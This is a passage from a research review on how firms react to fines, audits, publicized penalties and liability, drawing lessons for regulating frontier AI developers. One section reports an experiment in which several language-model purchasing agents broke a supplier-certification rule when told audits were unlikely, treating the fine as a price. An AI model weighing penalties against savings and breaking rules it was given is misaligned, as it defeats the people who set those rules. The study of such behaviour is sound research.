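Reading about the proposed federal law reduced planned adoption by about 16%. The share of the budget for developing an AI strategy rose, mostly at the expense of training current employees and buying software. The share for research and development stayed flat, and the total budget did not clearly change.

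Lee and colleagues conclude that regulation makes firms "think". It is less clear that regulation makes them spend more on safety, because safety was not one of the six budget categories. In the published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2022), Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues describe strategy spending as including ethical issues, but the survey defined this category only as developing an AI strategy that fits the company's overall business strategy. Some of the strategy money could easily go to compliance paperwork.

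The managers also rated the importance of several ethical issues on a five-point scale. All four regulation texts raised the rating for safety and accidents, which is a fairly strong result because the control group had also just read about safety. The texts on existing laws and privacy law increased concern about privacy, and the text on industry regulators increased concern about transparency. None of the texts clearly changed concern about layoffs.

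Managers who read about existing laws faced no change in their legal position, yet they cut their adoption plans about as much as managers who read about a new law. The memory of a crackdown might work similarly, by drawing attention to a risk that already existed. But the managers answered within minutes of reading, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

Lee and colleagues also recommend adapting regulation to each industry, partly because the text on industry regulators did not significantly reduce planned adoption. This evidence seems weak because the estimate for that group is too imprecise to distinguish from those for the other groups, and because managers in transportation read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to innovation.

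Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, by the same researchers, cautions that the experiment measured managers' intentions rather than their actions. It also suggests that regulation could slow companies that use AI while encouraging those that produce it to invest in neglected areas. The drop in planned adoption came mainly from companies with less than $10 million in revenue, which have little in common with frontier developers. None of the texts that managers read described a penalty against a particular company.

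### The bomb crater effect

Laboratory tax experiments come closer to testing enforcement memory, because participants pay real penalties and then decide again. In experiments that Guala and Mittone published in 2005 and 2006, participants filed taxes for 60 rounds. The most robust finding, according to *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies* (Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues, 2009), was that compliance fell sharply right after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb crater effect, after First World War soldiers who supposedly hid in fresh craters because they thought a second bomb was unlikely to land there.

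There are two main explanations. Participants may misjudge chance, believing that one audit makes another less likely soon, or they may want to recover the money they lost to a fine.

Kastlunger and colleagues ran an experiment in which 120 business students in Italy earned 1,000 units and owed 200 in tax in each of 60 rounds. The students knew that the chance of an audit was 15%, and that anyone caught evading would repay the tax plus a fine of three times that amount. Evading 100 units therefore saved 100 and cost 60 on average, so paying nothing would have maximized expected earnings. The students still paid more than half of what they owed.

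In the group with randomly timed audits, 53% of the participants who had paid their taxes in full paid less in the round after an audit, compared with 37% of the evaders. The full payers had no fine to recover, so the wish to recover losses cannot be the whole explanation. The results favor the explanation that participants misjudged the chance of another audit, although somewhat less than the figures suggest, because evaders who were already paying nothing could not pay less.

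Kastlunger and colleagues think recovering losses plays a minor role. Among evaders who cut their payments further, those with larger fines paid less in the next round (a correlation of −0.47). But the people with the largest fines were already paying the least, so some correlation would appear even if nobody cared about recovering losses.

The timing of audits also mattered. Every group was audited nine times, but when the audits began with three in a row, the crater disappeared and participants became more likely to pay in full after an audit. They had apparently learned that a second audit could follow immediately. In a follow-up with 60 students, two audits in a row at the start were enough to prevent the crater. Auditing every second round worked badly. Participants seem to have figured out the pattern, and they paid about 8,000 units in taxes and fines, compared with 9,600 in the other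 groups.

A later experiment casts doubt on both explanations. In *The Bomb-Crater Effect of Tax Audits*, Mittone, Panebianco and Santoro (2016) asked 144 students to estimate the number of audits in each round, and let them see whether five other participants had been audited. Some students updated their estimates correctly but still showed a strong bomb crater effect, which they should not have done if misjudged chance caused it. There was no clear sign of loss recovery either. Mittone and colleagues suggest that people may calculate the risk correctly but then act on the emotions that their own audit provoked.

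Earnhart and Friesen distinguish between revising an estimate and experiencing a penalty, which allows for the same split. In the tax experiments, however, the experience made people less compliant, so we can't assume that an unpleasant crackdown always makes a company more careful.

Audits of other people had no apparent effect on what the students whose estimates were correct paid, even though these students took those audits into account in their estimates. This seems to conflict with Thornton and colleagues' survey, in which most officials had acted on news of another firm's penalty. One possible reason is that the students learned only that an audit had taken place, not whether anyone had paid a fine.

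### Early audits and fading memory

Audits early in the experiment had a longer-lasting effect, which Mittone called the echo effect. In one of Kastlunger and colleagues' groups, all nine audits came in the first 20 rounds. Average payments rose from 123 units in the first ten rounds to 144 in the next ten, then held at 141 for ten rounds without audits. After that they fell to 104, then 82, then 71.

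Another group of students went through the same sequence of audits starting in round 20, but the audits changed their behavior very little. Their average payment stayed between 117 and 129 units until the last ten rounds, when it fell to 104. These students had settled on a strategy before the first audit.

In the follow-up experiment, moving one of the nine audits to just after round 31, as a reminder, kept tax payments from falling significantly until the last ten rounds. This suggests that a regulator with a fixed budget could benefit from saving some enforcement for after a crackdown. However, average payments over all 60 rounds did not differ significantly among the four groups in the main experiment, so the timing of audits may shift when people comply without raising total payments.

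Because the researchers controlled the audits, these experiments give good evidence that an audit can change later behavior and that the order of audits matters. They are much weaker evidence about companies, because the participants were students who earned about €10, decided alone and were audited at random. A real regulator may keep watching a company it has just penalized, and in Dilmé and Garrett's model a conviction is a sign that the regulator is still inspecting. Evading tax also differs from neglecting safety, since a tax evader who avoids an audit suffers no harm, while a careless developer can still have an accident.

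A developer's lawyers would probably correct an obvious mistake about the odds of another investigation, but they would have less influence over a finance department that wants to cut costs to make up for a large fine. The wish to recover losses could therefore matter more in a company than it did in the laboratory, and field studies of corporate tax audits are a better place to look for it.

### Language models in the role of companies

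In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play a user, a developer and a regulator, using OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others. The payoffs came from Alalawi and colleagues' model, in which users may refuse AI overseen by regulators with poor records.

The two language models led to opposite conclusions. In single games, letting users see the regulator's record increased trust and made development safer with GPT-4o, but with Mistral Large, users refused the AI, the developer ignored the rules and the regulator did not enforce them. Over ten rounds, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, whereas with Mistral Large cooperation dipped and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues compare choosing a language model to choosing which people to recruit for an experiment, and they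 present their explanations for the differences as hypotheses.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how information about penalties affects AI agents. The researchers asked twelve language models to recommend suppliers for a midsize company and told them to keep costs down. A state rule required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

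When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always obeyed it. Adding that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400 reduced compliance in several models. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, although five models still complied every time. The fine equaled the saving from breaking the rule, so with an audit unlikely, breaking it paid off on average. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which parents picked up their children late more often after a daycare center introduced a fine, because they treated the fine as a price.

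News that another company had paid a fine had the opposite effect. When the prompt described the rule more neutrally and the expected penalty was low, this news raised compliance from 8% to 92% in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. If companies reacted the same way, a visible penalty against a competitor would deter them far more than a published schedule of small fines.

There is little reason to expect AI agents to respond to fines as companies do. A language model loses no money when it pays a fine, and researchers write its goals into the prompt, whereas a company's directors, investors and engineers may disagree about what the company should do. Models also learn from what people have written about regulation, so their choices may reflect common opinions about how companies behave. In the purchasing experiment, the agents read about the fine moments before deciding,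 so they did not have to remember it. These results are better evidence of how AI agents behave, which matters if companies let them make regulated decisions.

### What companies report about uncertainty

Surveys reach real executives, but they record what people say they do and why. The law firm Dentons surveyed 450 business leaders in the UK, Ireland and the Middle East. According to Scottish Legal News' *AI investment trapped by regulatory uncertainty*, the leaders expect large gains from AI but are delaying investment because the rules are fragmented and keep changing.

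According to Data Centre Solutions' *UK CEOs push ahead with AI as European rivals struggle with regulation*, 21% of the UK chief executives in a 2025 Harris Poll of large companies reported canceling an AI project because of regulatory uncertainty. They were at least reporting something they had done rather than something they intended to do, but nobody checked whether regulation was the real reason. Some may have blamed it for projects that failed on their own. The sponsors also had commercial interests, since Dentons sells legal advice and Dataiku, which commissioned the Harris Poll, sells AI software.

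Companies that complain about uncertainty do not necessarily change their plans. In a 2026 survey by the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson, clients expressed concern about fragmented rules, but 42% of respondents said their AI plans had not changed, according to Global Legal Post's *Companies deploying AI without ‘understanding’ risks and legal impacts*.

These surveys cover AI adoption rather than safety. PwC (2025) did ask 310 US business leaders about the biggest barriers to putting responsible AI into practice. The options included cultural resistance, limited budgets, a lack of tools and unclear ownership, but not regulatory uncertainty. Anyone who considered it the main barrier could only choose "something else", so the survey provides no evidence on whether regulatory uncertainty is a major barrier.

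*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on people who work on responsible AI, finds that they often cite regulatory risk to persuade their companies to invest in it. Laws that have not yet taken effect can serve this purpose as well as existing ones, and the argument works especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. A recent crackdown would presumably strengthen their argument, though a team that won its budget by citing a regulation might have received the money anyway.

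## How firms behave in the years after a fine, inspection or audit

Regulators' records can show what real companies did over several years, which laboratory experiments and surveys cannot. The best records come from American pollution control, workplace safety and taxation, where agencies have penalized many similar companies and kept checking on them afterward.

### How one fine affects other mills

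Large paper mills in the United States have permits that limit how much organic waste and suspended solids they can discharge into rivers, and they must report their discharges every month. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills committed 423 violations in that period, and regulators imposed 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

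In the year after a mill was fined, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% at other mills in the state and 67% at the fined mill. The difference was too small to distinguish from zero, so a fined mill seems to have learned little more from its fine than its neighbors did.

The percentages are large partly because violations were rare. Just over 2% of mills were in violation in an average month. At that rate a state with ten mills would have about 2.4 monthly violations a year, and a fine would prevent about 1.6 of them.

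The existence of a fine mattered more than its size. Shimshack and Ward estimate that doubling a fine would reduce violations by only about 7%. The 44 formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. Mills apparently needed to see that the regulator would impose a financial penalty, even a modest one.

These results warrant caution because the mills reported their own pollution and knew about inspections in advance. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present, but they acknowledge that their test would miss a mill that cut its pollution only for the visit. A state might also start imposing fines as part of a broader change in attitude, in which case the mills were responding to more than the fine.

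The mills paid closer attention to other firms' penalties than did the managers in Thornton and colleagues' survey, who remembered few of them, but the mills also had less to keep track of. The sample had only about nine large mills per jurisdiction, and regulators rarely fined any of them.

### Why mills within their limits also cut pollution

In a simple model, a mill that already obeys the law has no reason to respond to a fine. Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, tested this prediction using data up to 2004 on 251 mills and 39 fines. On average, the mills discharged less than 40% of the organic waste and about 30% of the solids that their permits allowed.

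In the year after a mill was fined, average discharges from other mills in the same state fell by about 6% for organic waste and 8% for solids. Mills close to their discharge limits tended to cut more, but discharges from cleaner mills also fell.

One explanation is that mills cannot fully control what they discharge. Treatment relies on microorganisms sensitive to temperature, acidity and light. About half of the organic waste violations came from mills that usually discharged less than half of what they were allowed. A mill that becomes more worried about fines therefore has reason to leave a wider margin below its limit. The same treatment removes both organic waste and solids, so reducing one also reduces the other. Shimshack and Ward found that mills with a higher risk of an organic waste violation cut both pollutants more after a fine, while a higher risk of a solids violation made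 no clear difference to either.

AI developers can't fully control their products, so fear of a penalty might lead them to build in a margin of safety. Some of this work would probably reduce several risks at once, as better monitoring for misuse does. But a company can only leave a margin if it can measure how close it is to the legal limit.

### When regulators publicize a penalty

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration can inspect only a tiny fraction of workplaces each year. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not announce the cutoff publicly. Facilities just below the cutoff were therefore much like those just above it, but less likely to appear in the local newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this rule to measure how publicity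 about one facility affected others.

When a facility's penalty was just above the cutoff for a press release, inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at other facilities in the same sector within 5 km than when the penalty was just below it. But the regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented 0.40 / 0.24, or about 1.7, violations per inspection, a 73% reduction from the about 2.3 that inspectors would otherwise have found.

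Johnson repeated the calculation for larger areas. The ranges below follow from the standard errors.

| Distance from the publicized facility | Fewer violations per inspection | Approximate 95% range | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 1.68 | 0.4 to 2.9 | 73% |
| Up to 10 km | 0.84 | 0.0 to 1.6 | 37% |
| Up to 25 km | 0.81 | 0.3 to 1.4 | 37% |
| Up to 50 km | 0.66 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 30% |

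The ranges are wide, so the evidence supports a substantial effect much better than it supports the exact figure of 73%. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) compares the 73% with an earlier estimate that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected facility by 48%. So facilities near a publicized one may have improved more than they would have if OSHA had inspected them.

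Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release, because a press release reaches many facilities. In a presentation of the research, Johnson (2022) reports that facilities within 50 km improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) counted only facilities within 5 km and estimated a minimum of 40 inspections.

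In the same draft, Johnson found no effect on facilities in other sectors, but nearby facilities in the same sector had 47% fewer inspections triggered by a death or by the hospitalization of at least three workers. This suggests that employers made their workplaces safer rather than just getting better at passing inspections. The evidence on the publicized facilities themselves is weaker. They had fewer violations afterward, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant once Johnson excluded inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents.

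Shimshack and Ward think that mills responded to a fine because it changed their view of the regulator. Johnson argues that employers mainly feared their own workers' reaction to bad publicity. Press releases reduced violations by about 1.8 per inspection in areas where unions were strong and had no effect where unions were weak. Customers can also react in ways that cost a firm money. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized its violations, according to Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy. A former OSHA director told Johnson that company lawyers had said their clients worried more about the press release than about the fine.

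AI engineers seldom belong to unions, but many can easily find another job, which may give them the kind of power a union would over an employer with a bad safety record. If so, a public account of what a developer did wrong could deter its competitors even when the fine is trivial. Johnson's study can't confirm this because it measured workers' power only by the strength of unions.

### Higher penalties for repeat violators

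Regulators can also treat repeat violators more harshly. Under American air pollution rules, repeat offenders face high fines, and the Environmental Protection Agency can designate them "high priority violators". Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated a model of how plants decide when to invest in pollution control and used it to simulate removing this escalation. Pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and keeping damage constant would require 519% more in fines.

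Escalating fines can prompt the same repairs as uniformly high fines while plants pay less in penalties. Suppose a plant violates its permit by accident, and will do so again next year unless it spends $80,000 on repairs. If the fine is $90,000 for every violation, the plant pays once and then makes the repairs to avoid a second fine. If the fine is $10,000 for the first violation and $90,000 for the second, the plant still makes the repairs but pays only $10,000 in fines, because the larger fine applies only to plants that have not fixed the problem.

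The figures from Blundell and colleagues come from a simulation, so they depend on how well the model describes plants' planning. Still, escalating penalties have the advantage of relying less on what managers remember, because a new manager can look up the plant's status and find out what the next violation would cost.

Escalating penalties require a first violation small enough for everyone to recover from. In AI, this could be a late incident report or missing test results. Such penalties would do little about a hazard that first appears as a catastrophe.

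### How long the effect lasts

Among the paper mills, the effect of a fine faded quickly. The estimated reduction in violations shrank from about 64% in the first year to 27% in the second, when it was no longer statistically significant. The effect of an inspection was about a sixth as large in the second year as in the first.

OSHA's press releases had a more lasting effect. Facilities near one whose penalty was just above the cutoff for a press release had 0.42 fewer violations per inspection in the first six months, 0.70 fewer in the next six, 0.37 fewer in the second year and 0.50 fewer in the third. These estimates are imprecise, but they show no clear decline in the effect over three years.

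The kind of safety work may explain the difference. A guardrail stays in place after the manager has forgotten why the company installed it, but a mill must run its treatment process carefully every month. If this explanation is right, a crackdown on AI developers would have a longer effect on things they build once, such as testing tools, than on work they must keep paying for, such as monitoring.

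DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, found that American corporations became gradually more aggressive about avoiding taxes for a few years after a tax audit, then sharply less so.

The slides *The Impact of Legal Enforcement* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2013) present an earlier version of this work, which used about 8 million corporate tax records from 1996 to 2009. About 250,000 of those records were connected to an audit. Audited corporations paid higher tax rates overall, but this doesn't show that audits make companies more honest, because large corporations both pay higher rates and face more audits. When DeBacker and colleagues compared each corporation with itself over time, the rate fell after an audit and then gradually recovered.

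Forgetting cannot easily explain this pattern, because the corporations became more careful as time passed after the audit. Audited corporations went about 3.9 years between audits, so they could reasonably expect a quiet period followed by a growing risk. In the laboratory experiments that found a bomb crater effect, the chance of an audit was the same in every round, whereas a real corporation may be right to believe that a second audit is unlikely to come soon.

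The mills and the corporations may both have been using the regulator's last action to predict its next one. Mills may have taken a fine as a sign that the regulator had become stricter and would issue more fines, while corporations may have taken a completed audit as a sign that they would not be audited again soon. A frontier developer could draw either conclusion from an investigation, but expecting a reprieve is less plausible when there are so few developers that even a small agency can watch all of them continuously.

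DeBacker and colleagues also found that corporations became more aggressive when an audit increased their tax bill. The researchers suggest that the corporations were learning how large the penalties are, although the finding would also fit an attempt to recover the money, as some participants in the tax experiments may have done. If the researchers are right, the corporations presumably found the penalties less severe than they had feared, and the same could happen after a fine that is small for an AI developer.

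Other studies of tax audits differ on how long the effects last, and even on their direction. ProMarket describes a study in which firms avoided less tax once an audit began and for at least three years after it ended. The effect was stronger when several tax authorities audited a firm at once. That study also tracked stock returns, so it covers publicly traded companies, which were very rare in DeBacker and colleagues' data, and it may be the better guide to large AI developers. *Firms Response to Tax Enforcement through Audits* reports effects in Chile that lasted up to one year, mostly among very small firms.

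Tax authorities usually choose whom to audit, which makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, avoided this problem by studying audits that the Internal Revenue Service assigned at random from 2006 to 2009. The audits substantially increased what taxpayers paid in the following years, but the increase was short-lived when the authorities had no independent information, such as employer reports. Sophisticated taxpayers also responded less. AI developers resemble the taxpayers for whom the effect faded, because they know far more about their own models than any regulator does.

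An audit that finds nothing wrong can reduce later compliance. Lederman (2018), in *Does Enforcement Reduce Voluntary Tax Compliance?*, cites a few studies in which taxpayers paid less after a clean audit, possibly because they came to expect fewer audits or smaller penalties. An AI developer that passes an official review might relax its safety efforts for the same reason.

Companies can also put other goals ahead of safety, whatever they expect the regulator to do. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler found that drug companies swung between safety and innovation after serious errors. Their data covered only eight years, so these swings probably take years rather than decades. Something similar could happen after a penalty, since an AI developer under pressure to release its next model has at least as much reason as a drug company to move people and computing power away from safety once a crackdown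 is over.

### Why AI developers may respond differently

Managers at a paper mill know which pollutants matter, what the mill's limits are and how close it came to them last month, so they can respond to a fine elsewhere in the state by running their equipment more carefully. A frontier developer has no comparable measure of the chance that its model will help someone build a weapon, and it may discover a new hazard only after release. Its managers could be just as worried about a fine as the mill's but have much less idea of how to respond.

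Regulators also received monthly reports from the mills and inspected each one about once a year, so a fine strengthened a system that was already checking for violations. Shimshack and Ward estimate the effect of one more fine within that system. Their estimates don't show what a fine would achieve without the reports and inspections, and AI firms are closer to that situation.

Rare interventions leave more time for deterrence to fade. If it faded as quickly among AI developers as it did among the mills, most of it would be gone within two years. A crackdown every five years would then leave developers with little fear of enforcement more than half the time. Johnson's results are more encouraging, but the employers in that study could still see new press releases, and OSHA continued to inspect workplaces in their area.

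*When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills, found that plants owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. A frontier developer might likewise respond more to a formal action than to a routine inspection. A $48,000 fine would make no difference to its finances, so only a much larger penalty, lost sales or publicity could deter it.

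Every AI developer will hear about a penalty against a competitor, but developers may dismiss it more easily than mills do. When a regulator fines a mill for exceeding a numerical limit, other mills with similar limits know they could be fined too. Without clear standards, an AI developer can decide that its competitor was unlucky or had made enemies in government, and change nothing.

Even a strong effect would be hard to detect among frontier AI developers. Shimshack and Ward could compare 23 jurisdictions over several years, and Johnson had more than 480 groups of neighboring facilities. When a government acts against one frontier developer, all the others find out within hours, so there is no unaware group to compare them with.

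## Drug and medical device makers after enforcement and lawsuits

Drug and device companies, like AI developers, have to decide what to invent next, and some of their inventions exist only to make a product safer. A paper mill, by contrast, makes much the same product before and after a fine. Research on drug and device companies can therefore show whether a legal shock changes the direction of innovation as well as the amount. Several of the shocks came from lawsuits and bad publicity rather than a regulator, so they are not strictly crackdowns, but they also gave companies a sudden reason to expect large losses.

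### Suppliers that left the implant market

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading US maker of implants that replace the jaw joint. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its product in 1983, but surgeons later found that the implants were breaking up and patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money.

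*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits over implants containing its material. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but fighting the lawsuits took ten years and cost over $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the material, and DuPont's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars.

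Lawsuits over silicone breast implants hit other suppliers at about the same time. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning all stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. They said they did not want to end up like DuPont. The lawsuits were a strong general deterrent, but they led suppliers to leave the market.

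Galasso and Luo compared patents in implant technologies, such as heart valves and artificial hips, with patents in other medical device technologies from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterward, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew.

Implant makers might also have cut back because patients had lost trust in implants or because they feared lawsuits themselves. Foreign implant makers would have had the same worries, but they could buy materials from foreign suppliers more easily. US firms' implant patenting fell significantly even relative to that of foreign firms, which suggests that the loss of suppliers caused much of the decline. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall. By one estimate, polymer sales for implants brought in only 0.005% as much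 revenue as polymer sales to other industries, so losing implant makers as customers gave the suppliers little reason to invent less.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted material suppliers from liability as long as they took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually relative to other devices four to five years later. It did not then rise above its old relative level, which suggests that companies had abandoned inventions rather than postponed them. Galasso and Luo call their analysis of the law illustrative and do not claim to measure its effect precisely. They estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not weigh this against any injuries that patients avoided.

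### Scanner makers that invented safer products

In October 2009, news media began to report that CT scanners, which use X-rays to build images of the body, had given some patients overdoses of radiation. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo compared patents and FDA product clearances for radiation devices with those for other devices before and after the reports. Makers of radiation devices developed more technology to reduce the risk and released more new products.

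Besides the change in news coverage, the FDA began to take substantially longer to approve radiation devices, relative to other devices, according to the study's *Online Appendices* (2020). So companies may have been responding to the regulator as well as to worried hospitals. Patents also don't show whether patients received less radiation.

The two shocks probably had opposite effects because scanner makers could reduce the danger and material suppliers could not. DuPont did not design the jaw implants, and it faced 651 lawsuits even though the polymer it sold was sound. Scanner makers could build machines that used less radiation, and hospitals that had read about the overdoses had a reason to buy them. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2023) points out that safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and in how well they protect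 a company from lawsuits. Features that reduce radiation doses plausibly did well on both counts.

The suppliers also had much less to lose by leaving. They gave up a negligible share of their sales, while the scanner makers had a business worth defending. With only one shock of each kind, it is hard to tell how much of the difference in response came from what the companies had to lose and how much from their ability to fix the problem.

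### When more liability starts to reduce innovation

In 1993, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published a study of large US firms in the 1980s. Its main result, according to Galasso and Luo, was that firms with higher liability insurance costs also tended to do more research and development for their size. But Viscusi and Moore found that at very high liability costs, more liability went with less innovation.

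An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a product earns $10 million before liability costs, and the company can spend $3 million on a redesign that halves those costs. The table gives the company's profit from each choice.

| Expected liability | Keep the old design | Redesign | Withdraw the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $6 million | $5 million | $0 |
| $8 million | $2 million | $3 million | $0 |
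| $16 million | −$6 million | −$1 million | $0 |

The company pays for the redesign only if it expects liability of between $6 million and $14 million. A shock that doubles its expected liability from $4 million to $8 million therefore makes the product safer, but another doubling, to $16 million, makes the company withdraw the product. If no redesign is possible, as for DuPont, the company never invests in safety and leaves the market once expected liability passes $10 million.

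Viscusi and Moore's evidence is a correlation, and inventive firms may need more insurance because new products are risky. A 2017 study by Galasso and Luo gives better evidence that liability can encourage innovation. It found that when US states passed laws reducing doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, medical device patenting fell, possibly because doctors had less reason to demand devices that prevent injuries.

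Lawsuits can also affect invention and product launches differently. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) links data on lawsuits to new product introductions at leading device companies. Companies that were sued, and others selling the same kind of device, became less likely to introduce new products. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies did not slow their patenting. If a competitor faced legal trouble over a medical chatbot, for example, an AI developer might likewise continue its research but release less in that field.

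### The price of going first

A company may also fall behind because it does not know what a regulator wants. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that companies with the first medical device of a given kind spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in FDA approval than companies that followed them. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for the first company.

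Stern considered two kinds of uncertainty, which *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* explains in more detail. The regulator may not understand how an unfamiliar device works, or the company may not know what its application should contain. The newness of the technology had little to do with approval times. Delays shrank when regulators published objective guidance, as Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen also note. But some of that improvement may have come from experience, because a regulator usually writes guidance after it has dealt with a few applications.

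Stern's result comes from ordinary supervision rather than a crackdown, but it measures the burden of not knowing what satisfies a regulator. The theory of uncertain standards is mostly about how much care a company takes, whereas Stern's result is about who is willing to go first. A pioneer helps the regulator work out what to ask for, which benefits its competitors. An AI developer that submits a new kind of safety evidence could similarly take on a burden that helps its competitors, and one with bad memories of a regulator might prefer to let another developer go first.

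### A reporting duty without fines

Two events in 2004 drew attention to drug trials with unfavorable results. In June, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed trials that cast doubt on using its antidepressant Paxil to treat children. The company settled for $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trials. In September, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

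Congress responded in 2007 with a law that requires the sponsors of many trials, the organizations or people in charge of them, to post results on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a detailed rule took effect in 2017 and settled the question. The rule also let the FDA fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each trial.

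*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials that could be publicly identified as due to report results under the new rule by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of these trials and for 63.8% when late reports are included. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018. The paper estimates that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but it found no record that the agency had taken any action under the rule.

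Many sponsors complied anyway. Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other nongovernment sponsors, and the most experienced quarter of sponsors had about twelve times the odds of the least experienced. The US government had the worst record, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time. Reporting rose sharply as the deadline approached, especially among companies. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

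A frontier developer has a large legal department, so by these figures it would probably comply with a reporting duty more often than the average sponsor. DeVito and colleagues argue that only routine fines and other sanctions will raise compliance with the trial law. Their study can't confirm this, since no group of sponsors faced a real risk of fines. They also checked only whether results appeared on the website, not the quality of those results.

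The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, almost 14 years after Congress passed the trial-reporting law. In February 2024, in response to a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, it agreed to publish its preliminary notices but declined to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Between 2013 and April 2026 it sent 232 preliminary notices and eight formal ones, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2200 Sponsors* put the maximum fine at $15,107 a day, but the agency's list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, showed no fines as of July 2026.

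On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials, and announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no reported results (FDA, 2026). That leaves about 70% with results, compared with DeVito and colleagues' 64% in 2019. It is unclear whether reporting has improved, because the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out. The agency also gave no figure for reporting on time. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

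Formal notices seem to work on the sponsors that receive them. UAEM, which campaigns for more enforcement, calls them highly successful in bringing compliance. Warnings without a fine had no detectable effect on paper mills, but an FDA notice identifies a specific missing report and gives the sponsor 30 days to deal with it before a fine becomes possible. Sponsors that have not received a notice have little to fear. Even if the FDA had sent all 232 preliminary notices in a single year, they would have covered less than a tenth of the trials in its March reminders.

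Public pressure without legal force achieved less. UAEM contacted sponsors with poor compliance records, and its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that compliance among 39 of them rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Some improved noticeably, while others stagnated or got worse. The outreach had no comparison group.

People also disagree about why results go unreported. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a law firm's blog, say the usual causes in their experience are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. If they are right, even a small fine might persuade executives to put someone in charge of reporting. A company hiding a bad result would need to expect a fine larger than the sales it is protecting before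 it disclosed the result.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Like the material suppliers, frontier developers sell a general-purpose product to many smaller companies. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where large suppliers might stop supplying risky uses, because harm is hard to predict and a start-up can go bankrupt, leaving its supplier to face the lawsuits. A developer that had watched a competitor lose such a case might refuse to serve small medical companies but keep selling its general chatbot.

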